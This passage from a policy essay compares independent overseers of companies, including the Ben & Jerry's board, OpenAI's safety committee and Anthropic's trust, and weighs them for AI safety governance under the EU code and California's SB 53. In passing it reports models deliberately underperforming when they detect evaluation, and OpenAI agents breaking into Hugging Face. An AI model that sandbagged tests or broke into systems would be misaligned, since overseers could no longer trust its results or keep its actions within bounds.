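Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. The directors have experience in areas including civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen says the company appointed them improperly, while a spokesperson says the appointments give the company the right governance under the agreement (Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy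 patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors know what happened to their predecessors and have good reason to fear losing their seats if they object. In the inequality V > p × S, this means p is high.

### Why Fried and Reiter favour an override

Critics of mission boards usually worry that the boards will do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, for example, predicts that commercial pressure will gradually weaken them. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but argue that such boards may also do too much.

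Fried and Reiter argue that a company can reward directors for raising profits, because it can measure profits, but has no comparable way to reward them for benefiting society. Investors can normally replace directors they dislike, but they cannot replace the members of a self-perpetuating mission board. In their view, these members, whom they call "guardians", answer to nobody and can spend investors' money on their own idea of the mission.

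The inequality also shows the problem, because it leaves out the cost to investors. A director whom nobody can remove can ignore that cost when objecting to a deal, just as the director in the warehouse example could ignore it when approving a bad one.

Fried and Reiter use the term "double trouble" for guardians who hurt investors and set back their own mission. They think it happened at Ben & Jerry's, where the fight gave Zinger permanent rights, and at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors dismissed Sam Altman and lost their own seats. They also think the risk grows with time. The first independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had served quietly on its old board, and nobody in 2000 could have predicted what their successors would do two decades later.

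Fried and Reiter's remedy is an override that would let a large supermajority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic's original trust allowed. Fried told Gioino (*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026) that he expects guardians to "back off" when investors strongly dislike a plan. He and Reiter don't expect investors to use the override when humanity is really at risk. Even investors who wanted to might fear public criticism or government intervention.

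The paper is more cautious than its summary of Ben & Jerry's as a "spectacular failure" suggests. Fried and Reiter accept that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little. They also say they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians fully protected from investors. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

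### How much harm the board did

Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement. But Unilever had also just published disappointing results, and one of the news reports they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but more unrelated events could have contributed over that longer period. By Gioino's count, the states sold almost $1 billion of holdings, less than 1% of a company then worth about $150 billion.

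Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, after the company failed to buy a business from the drug company GSK and the activist investor Nelson Peltz joined its board. Peltz had urged Jope to end the boycott, so the boycott may have contributed to Jope's departure. Ben & Jerry's board drew Unilever into lawsuits, took up its managers' time and damaged its goodwill, but nobody has shown that the board cost Unilever billions.

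Some investors think the social mission made them money. Whitney Nguyen, who directs impact research at the investment firm NorthStar, told Reuters that the mission "is the brand equity" and that Ben & Jerry's owners had dismantled it (Fortune (2026)). NorthStar probably isn't a typical shareholder, but a brand built on activism can lose customers by staying silent as well as by speaking out.

The directors' mission also suffered a little less than "the opposite of what they wanted" implies. If they had said nothing, Zinger would probably have kept selling under his licence. He didn't get the English trademarks, and the directors secured promises worth about $25 million for human rights groups and Palestinian farmers, though they say Unilever hasn't paid all of it. But they gave up any chance of ending the sales later. They also lost a board that had been useful on other matters, such as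 the Waterbury factory, and that loss may have hurt the mission most.

Whether the boycott was part of the mission is a matter of interpretation. Fried and Reiter say it was not, because the listed priorities concerned things such as sustainability and charity, the charter called the mission "nonpartisan", and Ben & Jerry's had agreed in 2000 to help Unilever sell its ice cream in Israel. The directors reply that the brand had campaigned on the Gulf War and Cold War spending long before the sale. The charter also mentions injustice in "international communities", which could cover almost anything. A mission to benefit all of humanity gives directors even more room for interpretation.

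### Too much independence or too little power

The directors could announce the end of the licence but couldn't enforce it. A chief executive they hadn't chosen rewrote their announcement, and Unilever then transferred the business without their consent. If they could have stopped the transfer, Zinger's licence would have expired and the plan wouldn't have backfired as it did. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power.

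On this reading, the mistake in 2000 was to give board members secure seats but powers that were narrow and open to dispute. More power would have solved only part of the problem, because a board that could end sales in Israel might have cost Unilever more. OpenAI's directors had full legal control in 2023 and still lost, because the employees could leave.

The evidence for either explanation is thin. Fried and Reiter find only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the trust and the foundation that control them depend on the companies' profits. They also exclude Patagonia, Mozilla and Bosch because they have no outside investors. These exclusions are reasonable, but two crises among three companies are too few to show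 how often such boards fail, especially since Ben & Jerry's had gone about twenty years without a public fight.

Counting crises also makes boards that do too much look more common than boards that do too little. A board that dismisses a chief executive or starts a boycott is in the news the same day, but one that approves a dangerous product may look sensible until the product hurts someone. If it never does, nobody will learn that the board missed the danger.

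Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will copy the fully protected boards. Gioino adds that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to start their own companies, didn't adopt guardians. Their choice suggests that founders see such boards as a burden, but it doesn't show whether the boards would make the public safer.

### Who would hold the override

A supermajority shareholder override would have effectively ended the independence of Ben & Jerry's board. Unilever owned all the shares, so it alone could have used the override to dismiss the directors whenever it liked. An override leaves guardians some freedom only if several investors have to agree to use it.

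Even then, investors will weigh mainly their own losses. Suppose a safety board wants to delay a model. The delay would cost investors $10 billion but remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage, an expected benefit of $50 billion. If investors would bear 2% of the damage, their share of that benefit is only $1 billion. The delay is well worth it for society, but investors would come out $9 billion ahead by overriding the board.

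Fried and Reiter's assurance that investors would hold back works best for a disaster that would kill the investors too, and less well for an accident that mostly hurts other people or a risk that investors don't believe in. A high threshold helps if enough shareholders care about safety to block the vote. But an override restrains guardians by raising p, which discourages justified objections as well as reckless ones.

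Who votes on an override matters as much as the threshold for passing it. Fried and Reiter expected a stock market listing to dilute the stakes of Anthropic's founders, making it harder for them to block an override, but the listing strengthened the founders' position.

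## Which independence mechanisms carry over to AI companies

Ben & Jerry's independent directors had very secure tenure, but Unilever could still give away the business they were fighting over. Tenure wasn't enough without the other features of independence. The table compares twelve overseers on all six features. The money column covers pay and any stake in the outcome.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who can remove it | Money | What it can block | Who informs it | Who can enforce its duties |
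|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund advisory committee | The GP, from investors' representatives | The GP can leave an investor off | Members' own employers pay them | Conflicts that the contract sends to it | The manager | Almost nobody |
| Weavering's directors | The manager | The holder of the appointing shares | No fees | On paper, most things | The manager and the bookkeeper | The fund, in practice its liquidators |
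| Directors of a trustee-owned GP | A trustee, usually the manager's choice | The trustee | Usually the fund, on the manager's terms | The GP's decisions | Mostly the manager | Mostly the GP itself |
| El Paso's conflicts committee | The GP's board, which the parent controlled | The parent | Fees, and for one member a large stake in the parent | Deals that the GP sent to it | The parent and a bank the parent had briefed | Investors, until a merger ended their claim |
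| Bankruptcy directors | A board the owner chose | The owner | The company, with future work coming from owners and law firms | Lawsuits against the owner | Their own investigation | The bankruptcy judge |
| Independent directors of mutual funds | The manager at first, then each other | Not the manager | The fund | The manager's contract, every year | The manager, under a legal duty | Mainly the SEC |
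| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Each other | The owner, if most of them asked (later also a disputed term limit) | The company | Some brand decisions | A chief executive the owner chose | The company, which the owner controls |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | The Foundation has a large stake in the company | Model releases | The company and some outside assessors | State attorneys general, against the Foundation |
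| Anthropic's trust | Each other | Each other, when one-year terms end | No stake in the company | Nothing directly, but it elects four of seven directors | The company, on request | The company and some stockholders |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Google | Google | Google salaries and bonuses | Releases in one case, otherwise nothing | Colleagues | Nobody outside Google |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Itself, with its trustees' approval | Its trustees, for misconduct only | A trust that Meta funds | Decisions on single posts | Meta and users who appeal | Its trustees |
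| SpaceX's board | Mostly Elon Musk | Musk, for the directors he elects | SpaceX | On paper, any company decision | Management | Shareholders |

None of them is strong on all six. The most common weakness is information, because most of these overseers get it from the people they oversee or from advisers those people chose. DeepMind's councils know the most, but Google can also dismiss their members most easily.

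### Appointment, tenure and pay

Outside appointment works only if the appointer wants the overseer to do the job well and knows enough to choose someone who can. Fund investors have the motive, since they lose money if they choose badly. Anthropic's trustees, who appoint each other, have only a duty and their reputations to motivate them. Most of SpaceX's board has no outside appointer.

Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* separates two reasons a company might do something unsafe. Its managers may care more about profit than safety, or they may honestly fail to see the danger. Appointing outsiders helps with the first problem but can make the second worse, because they know less about the product than the founders do. Weavering's directors could have caught a fraud by reading a name on a list, but a safety board has to judge whether a test measured the right thing.

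Weiss shares the worry about pressure from suppliers and staff, and thinks even well-meaning overseers may give way if the company would otherwise fail. Weiss also thinks unusual structures may put off investors and staff. That second concern looks overstated for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have raised enormous sums, but a small startup might find it harder to raise money with an unusual structure.

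An overseer's tenure is protected only if the company can't rewrite the rules. Ben & Jerry's had a rule against dismissing independent directors, but its new owner got around it with a term limit, which the directors say was unlawful. Google dissolved its external council. A company that wants to protect an overseer therefore has to give someone else a say over term limits, eligibility rules and whether the body continues to exist, as well as over dismissals.

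Term length also matters. Bebchuk and Hamdani point out that a minimum term stops a controller from quickly replacing a director who objects, while a maximum term limits how long the controller can reward a loyal one with re-election. A single six-year term with no renewal would do both. In the inequality V > p × S, the seat would then be worth only the fees left in that term, plus any jobs the controller could offer afterwards. Any AI company could easily adopt this.

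A board's pay is independent only if the company commits the money in advance and can't take it back. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements should insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. A safety board also needs a budget for staff. Twenty specialists at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, or $80 million over ten years. Meta promised $280 million in irrevocable funding for a board that rules on individual posts, so a leading AI developer could afford a safety board's staff.

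### Vetoes and information

A veto works only if the rules specify which decisions it covers and what happens if the overseer does nothing. A mutual fund's contract with its manager lapses unless the independent directors renew it. If an AI company's rules barred it from releasing a model without the safety board's signature, executives would have a reason to keep the board informed, because a board that knew too little could decline to sign.

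OpenAI comes closest. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the company's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, but the Foundation's safety committee can still halt the release. This veto is strong if the company has to wait for the committee's approval. Otherwise, the committee has to know when to step in.

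It's unclear whether a release at Anthropic has to go to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement to do so in the company's prospectus. If the executives can decide without the board, the trust can't use its power over four board seats to stop a release.

A veto can also be too narrow. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any release, so a board that can veto only releases would have had no say. The veto would also have to cover internal use of powerful models, and perhaps decisions to resume a suspended test.

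An overseer with a right to information needs a way to get it that doesn't go through the executives, and shouldn't have to know what to ask for. The company's test results, including the failures, could go to the board automatically. Transluce's agreement to give OpenAI's safety committee its unredacted findings is a start, although OpenAI still limits what Transluce can see.

### Enforcement by someone with standing

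Someone needs the legal right to complain when an overseer fails, and a reason to use it. State attorneys general have both in OpenAI's case, but the few parties who can enforce Anthropic's trust have little reason to. The trust doesn't have to make public filings, as loops notes, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the trustees had neglected their duties.

Public benefit status doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't let a bystander sue directors who put profit first. According to 凤凰网, it protects Anthropic's directors from investor lawsuits when they put safety ahead of shareholder value. Weiss thinks even that protection is worth less than it seems, because directors of ordinary companies already have wide discretion and courts rarely second-guess them.

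Timing matters as much as the right to sue. The Abu Dhabi Investment Council got Energy & Minerals Group to pause the Ascent sale because it knew about the sale in advance and had a contract to enforce. The public would need similar notice before a dangerous release, and an official or organisation able to seek a court order within days. Damages paid years later, as in the Boardwalk dispute, would come too late to prevent the harm.

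An AI company could write such a right into its charter or into an agreement like OpenAI's memorandum with California. Doing so would invite lawsuits, some of them frivolous. Giving the right only to an attorney general would reduce that risk, but attorneys general have many other cases and may be reluctant to take on a large local employer.

### Fund investors and the public

Investors in a private fund can choose a representative by vote, but the people exposed to AI risk live in many countries and want different things. Someone hoping for a new medicine may want a model released sooner than someone worried about a cyberattack would.

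Fund investors also sign a contract, so they can ask for an advisory committee or lower fees and walk away if the manager refuses. A bystander can refuse to use an AI model, but other people's use of it can still harm them.

A fund's losses are in money, so a court can at least try to put them right. An AI accident could kill people, which no court can put right, and even the financial damage may be more than the developer can pay. If a model did $5 trillion of damage and its developer was worth $1 trillion, most of the victims' losses would go unpaid. The developer would also have too little reason to prevent the accident, because it could lose at most $1 trillion.

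Finally, investors can punish a fund manager by staying out of the next fund, but the public has no similar way to punish an AI company. Customers can leave, but they may like the feature that puts other people at risk.

These differences make a dependent board more dangerous at an AI company. Fund investors can rely on contracts, go to court or decline to invest in future funds. These protections are imperfect, but they limit the damage a weak GP can do. The public has less protection, so more depends on the people inside the company who can say no.

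But the differences also make independent appointment harder to get right. Bebchuk and Hamdani want directors to be independent of the controller and accountable to the investors they protect. An AI company can make its directors independent by giving up its power to appoint and remove them, but it can't easily make them accountable to the public, because the public can't vote to keep a good director. The public also wouldn't know which directors were good, since the accidents they prevented don't appear in any accounts.

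The main safeguard may be government regulation rather than boards. People who live near a chemical plant rely on the government to set safety rules and inspect the plant, and they don't elect its directors. If governments could do this well for AI, it would matter less who appointed the company's board. For now, regulators often learn about a model late, while the company's board can act before the model is released. This is a good argument for having an independent board in addition to regulation, but not instead of it.

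### Directors whom outside shareholders elect

Bebchuk and Hamdani propose "enhanced-independence" directors for companies with a controlling shareholder, and Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) build on the idea. The controller would still choose most of the board. Outside shareholders would have a say over at least two directors, who would have the main role in approving deals between the company and its controller but no special role in ordinary business.

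Bebchuk and Hamdani separate three decisions: who first appoints a director, who re-elects them and who can dismiss them early. For each, the outside shareholders could have no say, a veto, or the sole power to decide, which gives 27 combinations. In one compromise they recommend, both sides agree on the first appointment, then the outside shareholders alone decide on re-election and have at least a veto over dismissal.

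Suppose a founder has 60% of the votes. A new director would need the founder's support and a majority of the other 40%. Three years later, a majority of that 40% could keep the director even if the founder voted against reelection. Once elected, the director would therefore have little reason to please the founder.

Several countries have tried versions of this:

- Israel requires at least two outside directors whose first appointment the other shareholders can veto. Those shareholders can later re-elect them against the controller's wishes, for up to nine years in all.
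- Italy reserves at least one seat for a candidate from a list that minority shareholders put forward. A 2013 study found such lists in 40% of board elections.
- Britain introduced a separate vote of the other shareholders on independent directors in 2014. But if they rejected a candidate, the company could hold an ordinary vote 90 to 120 days later, which a controller with a majority could win.
- The American Stock Exchange once required companies with two classes of shares to let holders of the weaker class elect a quarter of the board. Twenty-six companies still had such an arrangement in 2012, long after the rule had lapsed.

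One objection is that outside shareholders won't use these rights. One study found that Israeli institutions didn't vote on directors even when they had a veto. Bebchuk and Hamdani reply that a right can deter a controller even if investors seldom use it, and that large American investors are more active. To address fears of disruption, they propose keeping these directors in a minority and limiting their role to conflicts of interest.

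At an AI company, however, these directors would mainly protect shareholders. A profitable but dangerous release may suit both the founder and the other shareholders, so it wouldn't count as a conflict between them. Bebchuk and Hamdani would treat it as ordinary business strategy and leave it to the controller. At Anthropic, giving outside shareholders more power might even increase the pressure to avoid a costly pause.

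The proposal's division of power is still useful. The company and some party other than the shareholders could jointly appoint certain directors, and that party alone could later decide whether to reappoint them. The rules could limit these directors to a list of safety decisions. Choosing that party is a separate problem.

### Regulators, public officials and employees

The European Central Bank vets new directors of the euro area's largest banks and can reject them. An AI regulator with the same power could turn down a candidate who knew nothing about the technology or had close family ties to the chief executive, as Weavering's directors had to the fund's manager.

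But bank supervisors mostly check whether people are honest and competent. They can't easily tell who will stand up to a chief executive, and the bank still picks the candidates. British regulators approved bank directors before 2008, but several large banks needed rescuing anyway. An AI regulator would also need enough expertise to judge candidates. When the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and recruit far more aggressively.

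Public officials could appoint some directors themselves. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, shows how a legislature might divide the appointments, though for a different body. The law provides for a 14-member group to plan a public computing facility, once the state funds it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The speaker of the Assembly picks three members from labour organisations, a Senate committee picks three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, and a state secretary picks the other eight, a majority.

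Having elected officials appoint directors would give the public an indirect vote, because voters can remove those officials. But a government may want a model for its army, or want to beat another country, and an official may use the seats to reward allies. Splitting the appointments more evenly than SB 53 does would help, but not much if every branch of government wanted the same model released.

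Employees are a third group that could choose directors. In Germany, workers at companies with more than 2,000 employees choose half of the supervisory board, although the shareholders' side can break a tie. Employees of an AI company hear about failed tests long before outsiders do. Anthropic already gives its staff a vote in some disputes over one of its directors.

The problem with letting employees vote is that the company pays them and they often own shares in it. OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023 while they were waiting to sell their shares. A company could limit the vote to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a definition taken from SB 53. These employees would know more about safety and might care more about it. But the company decides who gets those jobs, so over time it could choose who votes.

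No single appointer avoids all of these problems. A board with one director from each source would be harder for anyone to control, but it might be divided and slow. A more modest version would let the company propose candidates, let a regulator reject them, and let a public body decide whether to reappoint directors after seeing a confidential record of their work.

### What the EU code and California law require

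Neither the EU code nor SB 53 specifies who should appoint an AI company's overseers. Developers of the most powerful models can voluntarily follow the code to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks companies to decide who oversees the most serious risks. To satisfy this part, a company can give the job to a board committee or to "suitable independent bodies", but it must also meet conditions on management and internal checks.

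The glossary defines an "independent external" person as one who is financially and managerially independent of the company and reaches conclusions free from its control, but it has no entry for an independent body. So a founder who elects most of the board could apparently meet the oversight condition with a committee of those directors.

Other parts of the code are more demanding:

- At least one senior executive should monitor risk without also running research or product development. (Smaller companies get some relief.)
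- The people responsible for managing risk should have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. An overseer with its own computing power could repeat a test instead of relying on the company's summary.
- The company should go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it has written and justified.
- The EU's AI Office should receive a report explaining that decision, without redactions except where national security law requires them, by the time the model goes on the market. In some cases the full report can follow up to 15 business days later.

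The regulator can check the company's reasoning, but it may not see the full case until the day of release or later. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities. The code also warns that a model may detect that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperform, in which case an overseer with every document could still be wrong.

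SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models above a set amount of computing. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, their "internal governance practices". This makes some promises enforceable. If a company's framework gave a safety board a veto, ignoring the veto would break the law. But the company could change the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

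The law also gives directors information from safety staff, who must be able to report serious dangers anonymously. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused in a report. Quarterly reports help with slow problems, but a company could release a model and cause harm within the same quarter.

Staff are also protected if they take a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company with authority to act. Outside evaluators aren't on that list. If a worker shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections lower p in the inequality for an employee who takes a serious concern to one of the listed recipients.

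Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure rules can deal with catastrophic risk. That assessment seems right for boards, because SB 53 makes it harder to keep directors ignorant without making them freer to act on what they learn.

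### A model that fails a safety test

Suppose a company's rules allow its new model to give useful help with a dangerous laboratory procedure in no more than 2% of test attempts, but the model does so in 6%. Engineers add a filter that they think solves the problem. Testing the filter would take six weeks, and each week's delay would cost the company $100 million. The executives want to release the model now.

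If management runs the council, its members understand the test and may well recommend waiting, but the chief executive decides to go ahead. A member who took the matter further would risk their career and bonus, and might reasonably trust colleagues who say the filter works. Going ahead might break the company's own framework, but a $1 million fine under SB 53 is less than the company would lose in two hours of delay. The company could also rewrite the 2% rule before going ahead.

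Next, suppose the company has a board of hired directors whom the founder chose. They receive a long set of papers two days before the meeting, with the failed test near the end. If they notice it, an engineer the executives picked tells them about the filter. They can refuse the release, but they depend on the founder for re-election and have no expert of their own. They will probably approve it and ask for regular updates. Their approval could do harm, because customers and regulators may think somebody independent checked the model.

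A trust that elects most of the board has a better chance. The directors it elects can vote for the six-week test without fearing the founder. Shareholders with 85% of the votes could abolish the trust, but organising that vote might take longer than the test. The threat would matter more for later delays. This assumes that the executives have to bring the decision to the board. If they don't, the trust may hear about the failed test after the release, when it can replace directors but can't undo any harm.

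If outsiders appoint the board and it has a veto, the company can't release the model until the board approves. The board receives the 6% result directly from the testers and has staff who can question the engineers. It can insist on the six weeks, even though they would cost the company $600 million.

Whether the board should insist on waiting depends on how likely the filter is to fail. Suppose a failure would create a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage during those six weeks, or $5 billion on average. If the filter has a 20% chance of failing, waiting prevents $1 billion of expected damage and is worth the cost. If the chance is 3%, waiting prevents only $150 million, and the board should allow the release. Ignoring other benefits and costs, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 12%.

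A board that bears none of the $600 million might insist on waiting at 3% too, which is the excessive caution Fried and Reiter worry about. Without its own experts, it might not be able to tell 3% from 20%. And if its veto covers only public releases, the company's engineers can keep using the untested model throughout the six weeks.
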